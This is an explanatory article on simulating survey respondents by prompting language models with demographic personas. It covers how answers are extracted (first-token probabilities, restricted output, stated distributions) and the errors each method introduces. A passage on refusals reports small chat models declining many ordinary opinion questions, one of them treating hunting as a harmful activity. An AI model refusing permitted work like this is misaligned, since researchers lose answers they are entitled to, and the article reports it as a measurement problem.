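# Zero-shot persona prompting of language models to simulate survey respondents: known failure modes

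## How a language model is made to answer a survey as a given person

Zero-shot persona prompting produces survey answers without interviewing anyone. A researcher describes a person to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and asks it to answer as that person would. The prompt contains no example answers, and the model gets no further training. The description, or persona, is usually a few sentences on age, sex, education, region and perhaps politics. A persona together with the model's answers for it is called a synthetic respondent. A set of synthetic respondents built to match a real population is called a silicon sample, and the researcher calculates percentages from it much as a pollster would.

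By 2026 there was a market for simulated respondents. In July, investors put $200 million into the start-up Simile, at a valuation of $2 billion, for AI "twins" that companies survey in place of their customers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs compared synthetic shoppers with 9,300 human respondents across 57 surveys on personal-care products (described in Popular AI, 2026, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*). Political campaigns are also prospective customers, and Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups of simulated voters for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) mentions hundreds of research papers on silicon samples and is still puzzled that anyone thinks such samples are a good idea.

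Simulating respondents appeals to researchers mostly because it saves money and time. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000. Polling has become far more expensive because fewer people respond, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). In a June 2026 survey, 86% of the panel members Pew Research Center sampled responded, but the rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since dropped out (*Methodology*, 2026). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), who introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, spent $29 on the model for their first experiment. Pew interviews only real people, according to its *Q&A* on the future of polling, and Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic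 surveys were a poor guide to public opinion.

### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Argyle and colleagues illustrate this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. With "eat" in place of "come", the reverse is true. A persona, such as a line about a churchgoing Texan early in the prompt, likewise shifts the probabilities of whatever follows, including the answer to a survey question.

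How the program picks a token depends on a setting called the sampling temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "agree" 60%, "disagree" 30% and "unsure" 10%, each option being a single token. At a temperature of 1, the program draws the options in those proportions. At 0.7, the setting Argyle and colleagues used, the proportions become 69%, 26% and 5%. At 0.3, the setting used in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), they become 91%, 9% and 0.2%. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it also removes most of the minority opinion from the simulated answers.

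Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it is given. Most models in public use are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests and hold conversations. For GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") that stopped where the model should fill in the answer. An instruction-tuned model is instead told to answer as a person with given traits. The further training also changes the probabilities the model assigns to answers, so a good result with GPT-3 can't be assumed to hold for a chat model without a new test.

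### The procedure in five steps

The first step is to take demographic traits from a real respondent. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, did this for 1,500 American adults whom the polling firm Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. Using real people keeps the combinations of traits realistic and provides a real answer to compare with each synthetic one. The choice of traits matters a good deal. Morris used age, gender, race, education, income, state, region, ideology and party. Taday Morocho and colleagues used eight traits, none of them political, from American records in the World Values Survey, a large international study of attitudes.

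Next the researcher writes the traits out as a persona, normally by filling the blanks of a fixed template. Where a record lacked a trait, Taday Morocho and colleagues left that clause out. The third step adds the question and its answer options. An invented prompt of the usual kind might read:

> You are a 52-year-old white woman from Ohio. You finished high school, your household earns about $60,000 a year, and you usually vote Republican. Answer the following question as this person would. Reply with one letter only.
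>
> Should your city spend more on buses? (A) Yes (B) No (C) Not sure

Morris asked for the wording of the chosen option instead of a letter, and randomly reversed the order of the options, as many real surveys do.

Fourth, the researcher extracts an answer. Some researchers take the option label with the highest probability of being the model's first output token (first-token extraction). Others let the model write a reply and search it for an option. Taday Morocho and colleagues allowed replies of up to 40 tokens and used software to search each one for an option number or text that matched only one option. They generated one reply per person and question, so they could not measure how much replies varied between runs.

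The last step is to weight and pool the answers. Real surveys reach some groups more easily than others, and pollsters correct for this with weights. If young men are 5% of a sample but 10% of the population, each of them counts double. Morris gave the synthetic respondents the same weights as the real people they were based on. The topline, the share of the whole sample that gives a certain answer, is the total weight of the respondents who gave it divided by the total weight of all respondents.

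Weighting corrects the makeup of a sample, but neither weighting nor a larger sample corrects wrong answers. Pew's June survey of 3,488 people has a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, and more respondents would narrow it, because that error comes from chance in who is selected. If a model errs in the same direction for all its synthetic respondents, generating hundreds of thousands of them will produce an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

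### Measuring the error

The real survey answers serve as the human benchmark, and a silicon sample can match them in one respect while failing in another. Most comparisons begin with the topline. The usual summary is the mean absolute error: for each answer option, take the gap between the synthetic and the real percentage, ignore its sign, and average the gaps. In Morris's test of opinion on Donald Trump's work as president, the best model produced 39% approval, 60% disapproval and 0% "don't know", against 42%, 55% and 3% among the real respondents:

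(|39 − 42| + |60 − 55| + |0 − 3|) / 3 = (3 + 5 + 3) / 3 ≈ 3.7 percentage points.

The average gap depends somewhat on how many options it includes. With two options the gaps are equal, so the average is the error on either one. If a question has several options that both the model and real respondents rarely choose, the average will be small even when the errors on the main options are large.

Subgroup shares are harder to match. In the same test, 85% of Black Americans in the synthetic sample disapproved of Trump, while the real figure was 70%. An error of that size in a small group barely changes the overall result, and errors in different groups may cancel out.

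Errors cancel even more among individual answers. About a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump had a synthetic counterpart who approved, but about as many errors went the other way, so the overall approval figure was only three points too low. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers person by person on 31 questions. Their two models picked the real respondent's exact answer 37% and 40% of the time, compared with 27% expected from random guessing. Without a persona, the same models scored 37% and 39%, so the demographic details added almost nothing. Both models were small (Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B) and the personas had no political content, so this is weak evidence about larger models with richer descriptions. It still shows why a test needs a version without personas, since a model may match real people's answers just as well without the descriptions.

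Finally, researchers compare relations between variables, for example whether support for a policy rises with age as it does among real people. Social scientists often care most about this comparison. Two samples could both show 50% support, one because older people favour the policy and younger people oppose it, the other because of the reverse. A researcher would then draw opposite explanations of opinion from them.

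### Where the method came from

In a paper circulated in September 2022 and published in *Political Analysis* the following year, Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model contains many biases, tied to different social groups, and that the right backstory in the prompt can select among them. Most discussion at the time treated a model's bias as one overall defect. Their approach depends on what they call algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which relations between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within real subgroups.

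An obvious objection is that the people who write on the internet are no fair sample of voters. Their reply takes one line of probability. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. The training text gives a model a distorted P(B), that is, the wrong mixture of people. Silicon sampling discards this mixture and substitutes the one from a representative survey. The repair works as long as P(V | B), the way people of a given background vote, is right in the model. Everything therefore rests on that second quantity, and no choice of backstories can mend it.

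Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer the persona from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form and content, and the relations between variables should match human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and instead asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

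Their first study had GPT-3 list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as participants in an earlier survey had done. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists without knowing the source. The judges thought 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by humans, about the same as the 61.7% for the human lists. GPT-3's lists carried somewhat less information about the supposed writer. Judges guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8% of them, compared with 60.1% of the human lists and 33% expected by chance.

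The second study, the most relevant to polling, took backstories from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and measured the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for..." with one candidate or the other. To compare GPT-3 with individual voters, the study counted any probability above one half for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote.

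| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Same vote, all respondents | Same vote, strong partisans | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 or higher in all three years, even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included party identification and ideology, which for a strong Republican comes close to stating the vote. Among independents, whose votes the model had to infer from the rest of the backstory, agreement in 2020 was barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict. Agreement on individual votes was highest in 2020, but the overall result was the least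 accurate of the three years, at six points too Republican.

In the third study, GPT-3 received eleven of a person's answers from the 2016 ANES and had to supply the twelfth. The study compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the GPT-3 data and in the human data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The average difference was −0.026, which is very small.

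Argyle and colleagues drew fairly narrow conclusions. They expected whole distributions to match, not individual people, limited the finding to American politics, and recommended using silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents. A company that sells synthetic respondents as a replacement for the survey is making a much larger claim. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applied the standard of algorithmic fidelity to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and found that its samples still differed meaningfully from human ones.

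### Demographic personas and digital twins

The third GPT-3 study, with its eleven earlier answers, was already close to using digital twins. A digital twin is a model of one particular person, built on what that person has said before in surveys or in an interview, whereas a demographic persona lists traits that many thousands of people share. Park and colleagues built their twins in 2024 from interviews with 1,052 people. There are also steps between the two methods, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) sets out four levels of detail: a full persona, a summary of it, demographics alone, and an empty persona.

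When a prompt contains only a person's listed traits, two people with the same traits get the same prompt, and so the same probabilities for every answer. Any difference between their synthetic answers is due to chance. Gligorić gives an example from a national diet survey. White women aged 66 to 70, of similar weight and on no special diet, differ widely in how much they eat in a day, and a model that has only this profile cannot tell them apart. A twin includes more information about each person, which the model could use to distinguish them.

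Companies use the word "twin" loosely, and Pew applies it to the synthetic respondents in its own test, so readers have to check what information the model received. More information does not guarantee accuracy. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested four approaches popular in the industry. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

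## Reading the answer from the first token

However detailed the persona, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, which the researcher must convert into one of the survey's answer options. First-token extraction does this before the model has written anything.

The researcher sends the persona, the question and the labelled options, often ending the prompt with "Answer:". Of the probabilities for the first token of the reply, the researcher keeps only those of the option labels, say A, B and C, and divides each by their total so that they add up to one:

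q(i) = P(tᵢ | S) / Σⱼ P(tⱼ | S)

Here S is the whole prompt, tᵢ is the label of option i, and the sum runs over all the labels. Software usually supplies the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, which the researcher first converts back to probabilities. A logprob of −2.41, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.09.

The usual rule then takes the option with the largest q(i) as the answer. Some researchers instead keep each persona's whole distribution and average the distributions over the sample. The two methods can give very different results. If a model assigns 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no" for every persona, the first method produces a topline of 100% "yes" and the second produces 60%.

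### Why it suited base models

A base model follows instructions poorly, so its written reply to a survey question may contain no usable answer. It might invent a second question, for instance. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why researchers ranked the probabilities of the available options instead. Some earlier language models, such as BERT, could output only such probabilities once researchers had fitted them to a task. In their vote study, Argyle and colleagues ranked the probabilities of candidates' names instead of option letters.

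The method, which makes scoring automatic, spread largely through exam-style tests of models, above all MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Researchers then applied it to opinions with OpinionQA, a question set made from Pew surveys. First-token extraction was still one of the most popular ways to get survey answers from models when *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared them, even though chat models had long since replaced base models in most uses.

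### When the reply opens with something else

Instruction-tuned models tend to reply in a conversational style, and many of their replies do not begin with a label. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model's first token has these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.62 | discarded |
| "I" | 0.20 | discarded |
| C | 0.09 | 50% |
| A | 0.05 | 28% |
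| B | 0.04 | 22% |

First-token extraction records C as the answer, with 50% of the probability after rescaling. But the three answer labels together had only 18% of the probability before rescaling, and the model's most likely reply is "Sure! I would choose A."

The error comes from treating the probability that a reply begins with C as the probability that it chooses C. To get the second quantity, one has to add up all the ways a reply could open:

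P(reply chooses C) = Σ P(opening) × P(reply chooses C | opening).

Suppose 90% of the replies that open with "Sure" go on to choose A, 5% choose B and 5% choose C, while those that open with "I" are all refusals ("I don't have personal opinions"). Then A gets 0.05 + 0.62 × 0.90, or about 61%, C gets 12%, B gets 7%, and 20% of replies are refusals. Rescaling assumes that the discarded 82% would divide among the options as the other 18% does, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

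If the labels hold 98% of the probability, the assumption hardly matters. The missing 2% can't shift any option by more than two percentage points, as long as replies that open with a label don't go on to give a different answer. Researchers who use the method should therefore report the labels' total probability before rescaling, which takes no extra work.

### How often the two readings disagree

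Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the problem on opinion questions. They tested six instruction-tuned models: Meta's Llama2-Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral-7b-Instruct, and the larger Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct. From OpinionQA they took 414 questions about public issues, leaving out those that ask for personal information. Each question went to each model ten times with the options in a different order. They also tried four wordings of the instruction:

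| Wording | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Low | select one of the listed options |
| Medium | select one and give only a single letter |
| High | select one and start the answer with a single letter |
| Example | select one, after seeing a sample question that ends "Answer: C" |

In the main test, the models always output their most probable token, without random sampling. For each question, the study checked whether the label with the highest first-token probability matched the option given in the written reply.

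Searching the replies for a letter followed by a full stop identified the chosen option correctly only 55% of the time. The researchers therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand, trained a classifier on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, where it was right 99% of the time. Classification errors can account for perhaps a percentage point or so of the disagreement they later found.

The mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the two readings disagree, was 66.2% for the smallest Llama2 model and fell with size to 13.3% for the largest. By comparison, two answers picked at random on a question with five options would disagree 80% of the time. Mistral's models generally did better than Meta's. Stricter instructions reduced mismatch in five of the six models, but a good deal remained even when the prompt asked for a letter at the start.

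The wording with a sample question produced more mismatch than the High wording in five of the six models. With the sample answer "C" in the prompt, the largest Llama2 model put its highest first-token probability on C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the High wording. The options were in random order, so an opinion could not have produced that preference. The written replies to the same prompts were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token answers and the written replies shifted towards A and B. They conclude that sample answers, though routine in exams, are a poor idea for opinion questions, which have no correct answer to copy.

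Wang and colleagues also checked whether a model kept to the same answer when only the order of the options changed. Their measure was entropy, which is zero if all ten runs give the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. (Why order matters, and why some models favour option A, is a separate problem.)

| Model | First token, Low | Written reply, Low | First token, High | Written reply, High |
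|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7b | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama2 13b | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama2 70b | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The written replies were at least as consistent as the first-token answers in every model except Mixtral. The advantage was largest in the small Llama2 models, where refusals may explain part of it, since a model that declines a question in all ten orders gets a perfect consistency score.

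These rates do not carry over to a silicon sample in 2026. The study used no personas, and a persona could change both how a reply opens and how often the model refuses. The models are also old. The mismatch was smaller in larger Llama2 models, probably because they follow format instructions better, so a current model may well show less of it. The study does establish that the two readings can differ greatly, and that a researcher can't detect this from the first-token data alone but has to generate the text and compare.

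### Refusals that turn into opinions

Much of the mismatch came from refusals. Wang and colleagues counted both replies that picked "Refused", which the Pew questions offer as an option, and replies that declined in free text. The smallest Llama2 model refused 51.4% of the time and the largest less than 10%. Some refusals had odd triggers. One reply declined a question to avoid promoting harmful or illegal activities, and listed hunting as one.

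First-token extraction hides most refusals. A reply that begins "I apologize" still leaves some small probability on A, B and C, and rescaling those probabilities to sum to one produces what looks like an opinion. Earlier work on OpinionQA excluded "Refused" from the possible answers and reported few refusals. Wang and colleagues included it, but their first-token reading still often missed refusals that were plain in the text. In a simulated survey, a model could therefore decline half the questions and the data set would show no missing answers.

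Even so, refusals explain only part of the mismatch. When the prompt included the sample answer, they contributed little for the 70-billion-parameter Llama2 model, and the bias towards "C" caused most of the mismatch.

### Which reading is better?

Opinion questions have no answer key, so when the first token and the written answer disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which to trust. The follow-up study, *Look at the Text*, used MMLU, where the answers are known. Its prompt asked for a single letter, but the mismatch rates were still 10.2% for Mistral-7b (version 0.2), 35.3% and 51.4% for the two smaller Llama2 models, and 56.8% for Google's Gemma-7b.

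Gemma scored 50.8% on its written answers and 30.2% on its first tokens. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first-token reading missed most of the knowledge shown in the written answers. Mistral, which had low mismatch, scored nearly the same both ways (53.6% and 53.2%).

Wang and colleagues then introduced typing errors into the questions, swapped words and reordered the options. Each of these changes affected the written answers less than the first-token answers in Gemma and both Llama2 models, while Mistral showed little difference between the two. Adding three further options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know") changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions in the models whose first-token and written answers often disagreed, but changed the written answers much less. In Mistral, both kinds of answer changed on around 25% of questions.

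Part of the problem was reading the wrong token. The Llama2 models open every reply with a token that is only a space, and Gemma mostly repeats "Answer:" before giving its letter. The researchers therefore also tried the second token for Llama2 and the third for Gemma, which made the readings slightly more stable, though still less stable than the text answers. First-token extraction also returned an answer to each of the exam's 895 questions on moral scenarios for Llama2-7b, even though the model had refused them all.

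The mismatch between the first token and the text answer occurs when the researcher turns output into a choice. This step is the same for exams and surveys, so results on exam questions are relevant to opinions, though some doubt is reasonable because surveys have no equivalent of a wrong exam answer. Wang and colleagues advise looking at the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown.

### Missing labels and variant spellings

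The same answer label can appear as different tokens. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423, and each has its own probability. The natural continuation is the version with the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the bare letter if it ends with "Answer: ". Published studies are split between the two.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared reading the space and letter together with reading them separately on 15 models. Reading them together gave better results in almost every case. The gain on MMLU was usually below three points but still changed which model ranked first, and on another test one large model gained over 11 points. The effect was bigger than that of reordering the options. A researcher can see which version scores higher on an exam, but opinion questions offer no such check, so two teams could publish different toplines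 from the same model because they treated one space differently. Labeling the options with numbers avoids this problem in Llama 3.1, which always treats the space before a digit as a separate token.

When options are written out in words, the first token may not identify the answer. "Very" could begin either "Very favourable" or "Very unfavourable". For vote choice, Ahnert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that indicated the same candidate, including lower-case spellings and fragments of a name such as "Tru". Counting only one token per candidate would underestimate support for those whose names can start in several ways, relative to other candidates.

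Many providers also return only the most probable tokens, and OpenAI's interface returns at most 20. If "Sure", "I", "Based" and their variants fill much of the list, an unpopular option may not appear. Its probability can't exceed that of the last token listed, so the loss is trivial when the answer labels have nearly all the probability, but serious when they have little, because rescaling then magnifies the shares of the labels that remain. Treating the missing option as zero also removes the minority answers that a silicon sample should reproduce.

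Newer models can put almost all their probability on a single first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on average and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. The base version was much less concentrated. These were mathematics questions, but if a survey reply is as concentrated on one first token and that token is not an answer label, the researcher is rescaling the tiny probabilities left for the labels.

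### What is possible in 2026

Full first-token extraction requires the probability of every label. Researchers can always get these probabilities by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. With commercial models, they can get them only if the provider returns them.

Models that reason before they answer raise a further difficulty. Their first token begins the reasoning and says nothing about the survey option. Ahnert and colleagues dealt with this by reading the first token after the reasoning had ended. But that probability depends on the particular reasoning the model has just produced. If r stands for one such passage,

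P(option | S) = Σ P(r | S) × P(option | S, r),

where the sum runs over all the passages the model might have written. One call supplies a single term of the sum. If the passage ends by settling on B, the next token will almost certainly be B, even if half of all passages would have settled on A. To recover the distribution, the researcher has to generate many passages and average over them, which takes away the main attraction of the method.

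Researchers cannot read the first token's probabilities from OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that requests must leave out token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". As of November 2026, the two strongest models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The same rule applies to the sampling temperature, so researchers who use Astra cannot adjust that either.

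Turning reasoning off has not always been enough to get usable token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users who had switched reasoning off reported that several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned a server error when they requested two or more alternative tokens. Requests for one token worked, but comparing options takes more than one probability. The errors were intermittent, and one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, found that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of probabilities when the request restricted the output to a fixed format, although the older GPT-4.1 had returned them. These user reports concern earlier models and may no longer hold, but they suggest that a study built on this feature could become impossible to repeat within months.

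Evidence about Google's models is weaker. An undated forum reply to Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, said that Gemini did not yet support token probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. This does not establish whether Google's own interface provides them.

In practice, this method is now mostly limited to open-weight models and commercial models with reasoning switched off. Researchers who want to simulate respondents with the most capable systems have to read the answer from the generated text instead.

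### Cheap, and a whole distribution from one call

The method is still defensible because it needs only one prompt and one token. Suppose a model would choose "yes" for some persona 30% of the time. An estimate of that share from 100 written replies would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the first-token probabilities match the shares in written replies, they give the figure from a single call with no sampling error. This saves considerable computation over thousands of personas and dozens of questions.

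Ahnert and colleagues found that reading token probabilities took orders of magnitude less computing time than generating free-text replies or using reasoning models. Forcing a model to output one valid option took about as little time as reading token probabilities.

The claim that first-token probabilities give a usable distribution of answers is harder to support. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared these probabilities with distributions they had requested. In one test, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The logprobs of the top two options differed by 14.75, so the model favoured one answer by about 2.5 million to one instead of the requested 2.3 to one. In all four such tests, one option received at least 97.6% of the rescaled probability.

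Raising the temperature can't fix this. Temperature divides the gap between logprobs, so reducing the gap from 14.75 to the 0.85 needed for a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The same thing happened with personas and real opinion questions when Jang and colleagues ran 100 persona-question pairs through GPT-4o 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs, and gave one answer in more than 90% of the runs for 80. For those pairs, a first-token distribution would put nearly all its probability on one answer. Such near-certainty is hardly right for most opinions, though it may be for the vote of a strong Republican.

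Instruction tuning appears to be responsible for much of this. In three families of small open models, the average total variation distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers was about 0.2 for the base versions and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned ones. (This distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match.) In OLMo-2, whose developer published the model after each stage of training, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. The base models had three examples in their prompts and the tuned ones had none, but when Jang and colleagues varied the strength of the tuning's effect while keeping the prompt fixed, the distance still rose with it. Argyle and colleagues therefore had better grounds for reading a distribution from GPT-3 than a researcher has with a chat model today.

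Ahnert and colleagues ran the most direct test for silicon samples, generating 32 million answers with personas from American and German surveys, ten open-weight models and eight extraction methods. The result most favourable to first-token extraction came from the 2016 ANES, where none of the other seven methods was significantly better at reproducing how subgroups divided between Clinton, Trump and not voting. However, that comparison excluded every set-up with more than 10% invalid answers, and methods based on token probabilities produce more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. Even so, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a regression estimated the distance from the real subgroup shares at 0.32, meaning that about a third of the simulated votes would have had to change to match them. On two German elections, with nine or ten options, the corresponding figures were 0.48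 and 0.58, and most other methods did significantly better.

The readings were also unstable. Ahnert and colleagues presented the same options in four formats, with and without letters and in normal and reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed across formats, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. First-token extraction scored 0.34 for the smallest models, 0.23 for the middle group and 0.27 for the largest. Agreement was no higher in larger models, which suggests that the problem will not disappear as models improve. The researchers advise against using methods based on token probabilities for simulated surveys.

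## Other ways of extracting an answer

Researchers who can't get first-token probabilities, or don't trust them, have to work from what the model writes. The simplest way is to ask for a letter and have a program search the reply for it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used a program that takes the first standalone capital letter that is also an option label. This rule would count "A voter like this would choose B" as an A. The prompt asked for one letter and no explanation, so such replies were probably rare, but many researchers prefer to avoid this risk by controlling the form of the reply.

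### Restricting the output

Software can prevent the model from writing anything except a valid answer. At each step it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest and picks from what remains. In the "restricted choice" method of Ahnert and colleagues, the reply has to follow a template in JSON, a common format for structured data:

> {"answer_option": "Clinton"}

The model fills in just the last slot, where the software accepts only the survey's options. A variant adds a slot for written reasoning before the answer. Neither version requires access to token probabilities.

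The drawback is that refusals disappear, as in first-token extraction, because a model that would have declined the question still has to fill the slot. If every option is a single token, a restricted answer is one random draw from the rescaled probabilities q(i) used in first-token extraction, but calculated after the opening of the template instead of at the start of the reply. An option is the natural continuation there, so rescaling should distort less.

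Each run also produces only one answer per persona, and repeating the question may add little. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each rated the statement "I don't like changes" on a scale from 1 to 5, 20 independent times per persona. The 20 answers had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points on average, compared with 0.83 across the 30 real people behind the personas. One model chose 2 in 552 of its 560 answers.

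### Fixing the opening words

If the trouble with first tokens is that replies open with "Sure" or "I", the researcher can write the opening instead. The prompt then includes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My answer is", and the researcher reads the probabilities of the next token. This replaces the sum over all possible openings with a single term:

P(option | S, "My answer is").

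When a model's reply is started for it with words such as "My answer is", the term that follows can differ from the model's usual answer if the model would rarely have opened that way by itself. The reply also can't easily turn into a refusal after that opening. The method still requires access to token probabilities.

Ahnert and colleagues found that a fixed opening brought subgroup results closer to the real ones in two German elections but not in the American one. The answers remained unstable, with agreement across option formats of 0.32 in the largest models, little better than for plain first-token extraction.

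### Sorting free text afterwards

Another approach is to let the model answer in its own words, then assign the text to an option. Ahnert and colleagues used the same model for the assignment, prompting it as "an expert annotator" and asking whether the statement expressed a preference for exactly one option. Wang and colleagues instead trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies.

Some texts don't fit one option. "I'd probably buy it" could be a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and the second step has to assign one number. That step can also introduce errors, which a researcher will only find by checking a sample by hand.

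Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, objects that a model is not an independent judge of its own text. In that small study, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the expected rating to 87% of test answers and GPT-4o to 83%. In a further experiment with 345 cases, the errors of model ratings had about a quarter of the variance of those from a method based on similarity of meaning (0.21 versus 0.87). Vera Pichardo treats the narrow spread as a distortion, though a more accurate rater would also make smaller errors. GPT-4o's ratings of Claude's text had almost as narrow a spread as Claude's own, so self-grading is not the cause of the narrow spread. The errors also leaned in one direction, which is more worrying because such errors don't cancel out when a researcher pools the answers.

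### Asking for a probability for every option

With a distribution prompt, the model estimates how likely the person is to choose each option. Chen and colleagues used the instruction "Estimate the probability that this respondent would choose each answer option" and required a JSON reply, for instance {"A": 0.25, "B": 0.60, "C": 0.15}. The researcher then averages these numbers over the silicon sample. The model is forecasting the person's answer instead of playing the person, and the numbers it writes may differ from its token probabilities.

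In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) ran a test much like Jang and colleagues' test, asking models to simulate a biased coin whose probability of heads was given in the prompt. The token probabilities were again far from the given probability, but the results were much closer to it when the models stated the distribution or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

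They then asked five models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer questions from American and international surveys, and how interested those groups would be in 235 books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real distribution.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | not tested |

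GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.363. Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating a distribution and sampling from it a knowledge-to-simulation gap. Sampled answers had between 9% (GPT-3.5) and 44% (Opus) more error than stated distributions. Part of this is sampling noise, since 30 draws from exactly the right distribution would still miss it by 0.115 on average. The scores also combine persona prompts with prompts that included real answers to similar questions, and the persona prompts alone generally did worse.

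On two of the study's three question sets, crowd workers who guessed the groups' answers scored 0.250, while GPT-4's stated distributions scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people guessing what others think.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern on nine newer tests. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled answers one at a time. The main exceptions were models built to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for sampled answers and last for stated distributions.

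Chen and colleagues tested the two formats with individual personas, using two Claude models and two Llama models. They measured the gap between the pooled answers and the human ones with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If p and q are the two distributions and mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, then

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no option. The scale is unintuitive because small gaps barely raise the result above 0. If real people split 50/50 on a question, the divergence is 0.007 for a model that produces 60/40, 0.030 for 70/30, and 0.073 for 80/20.

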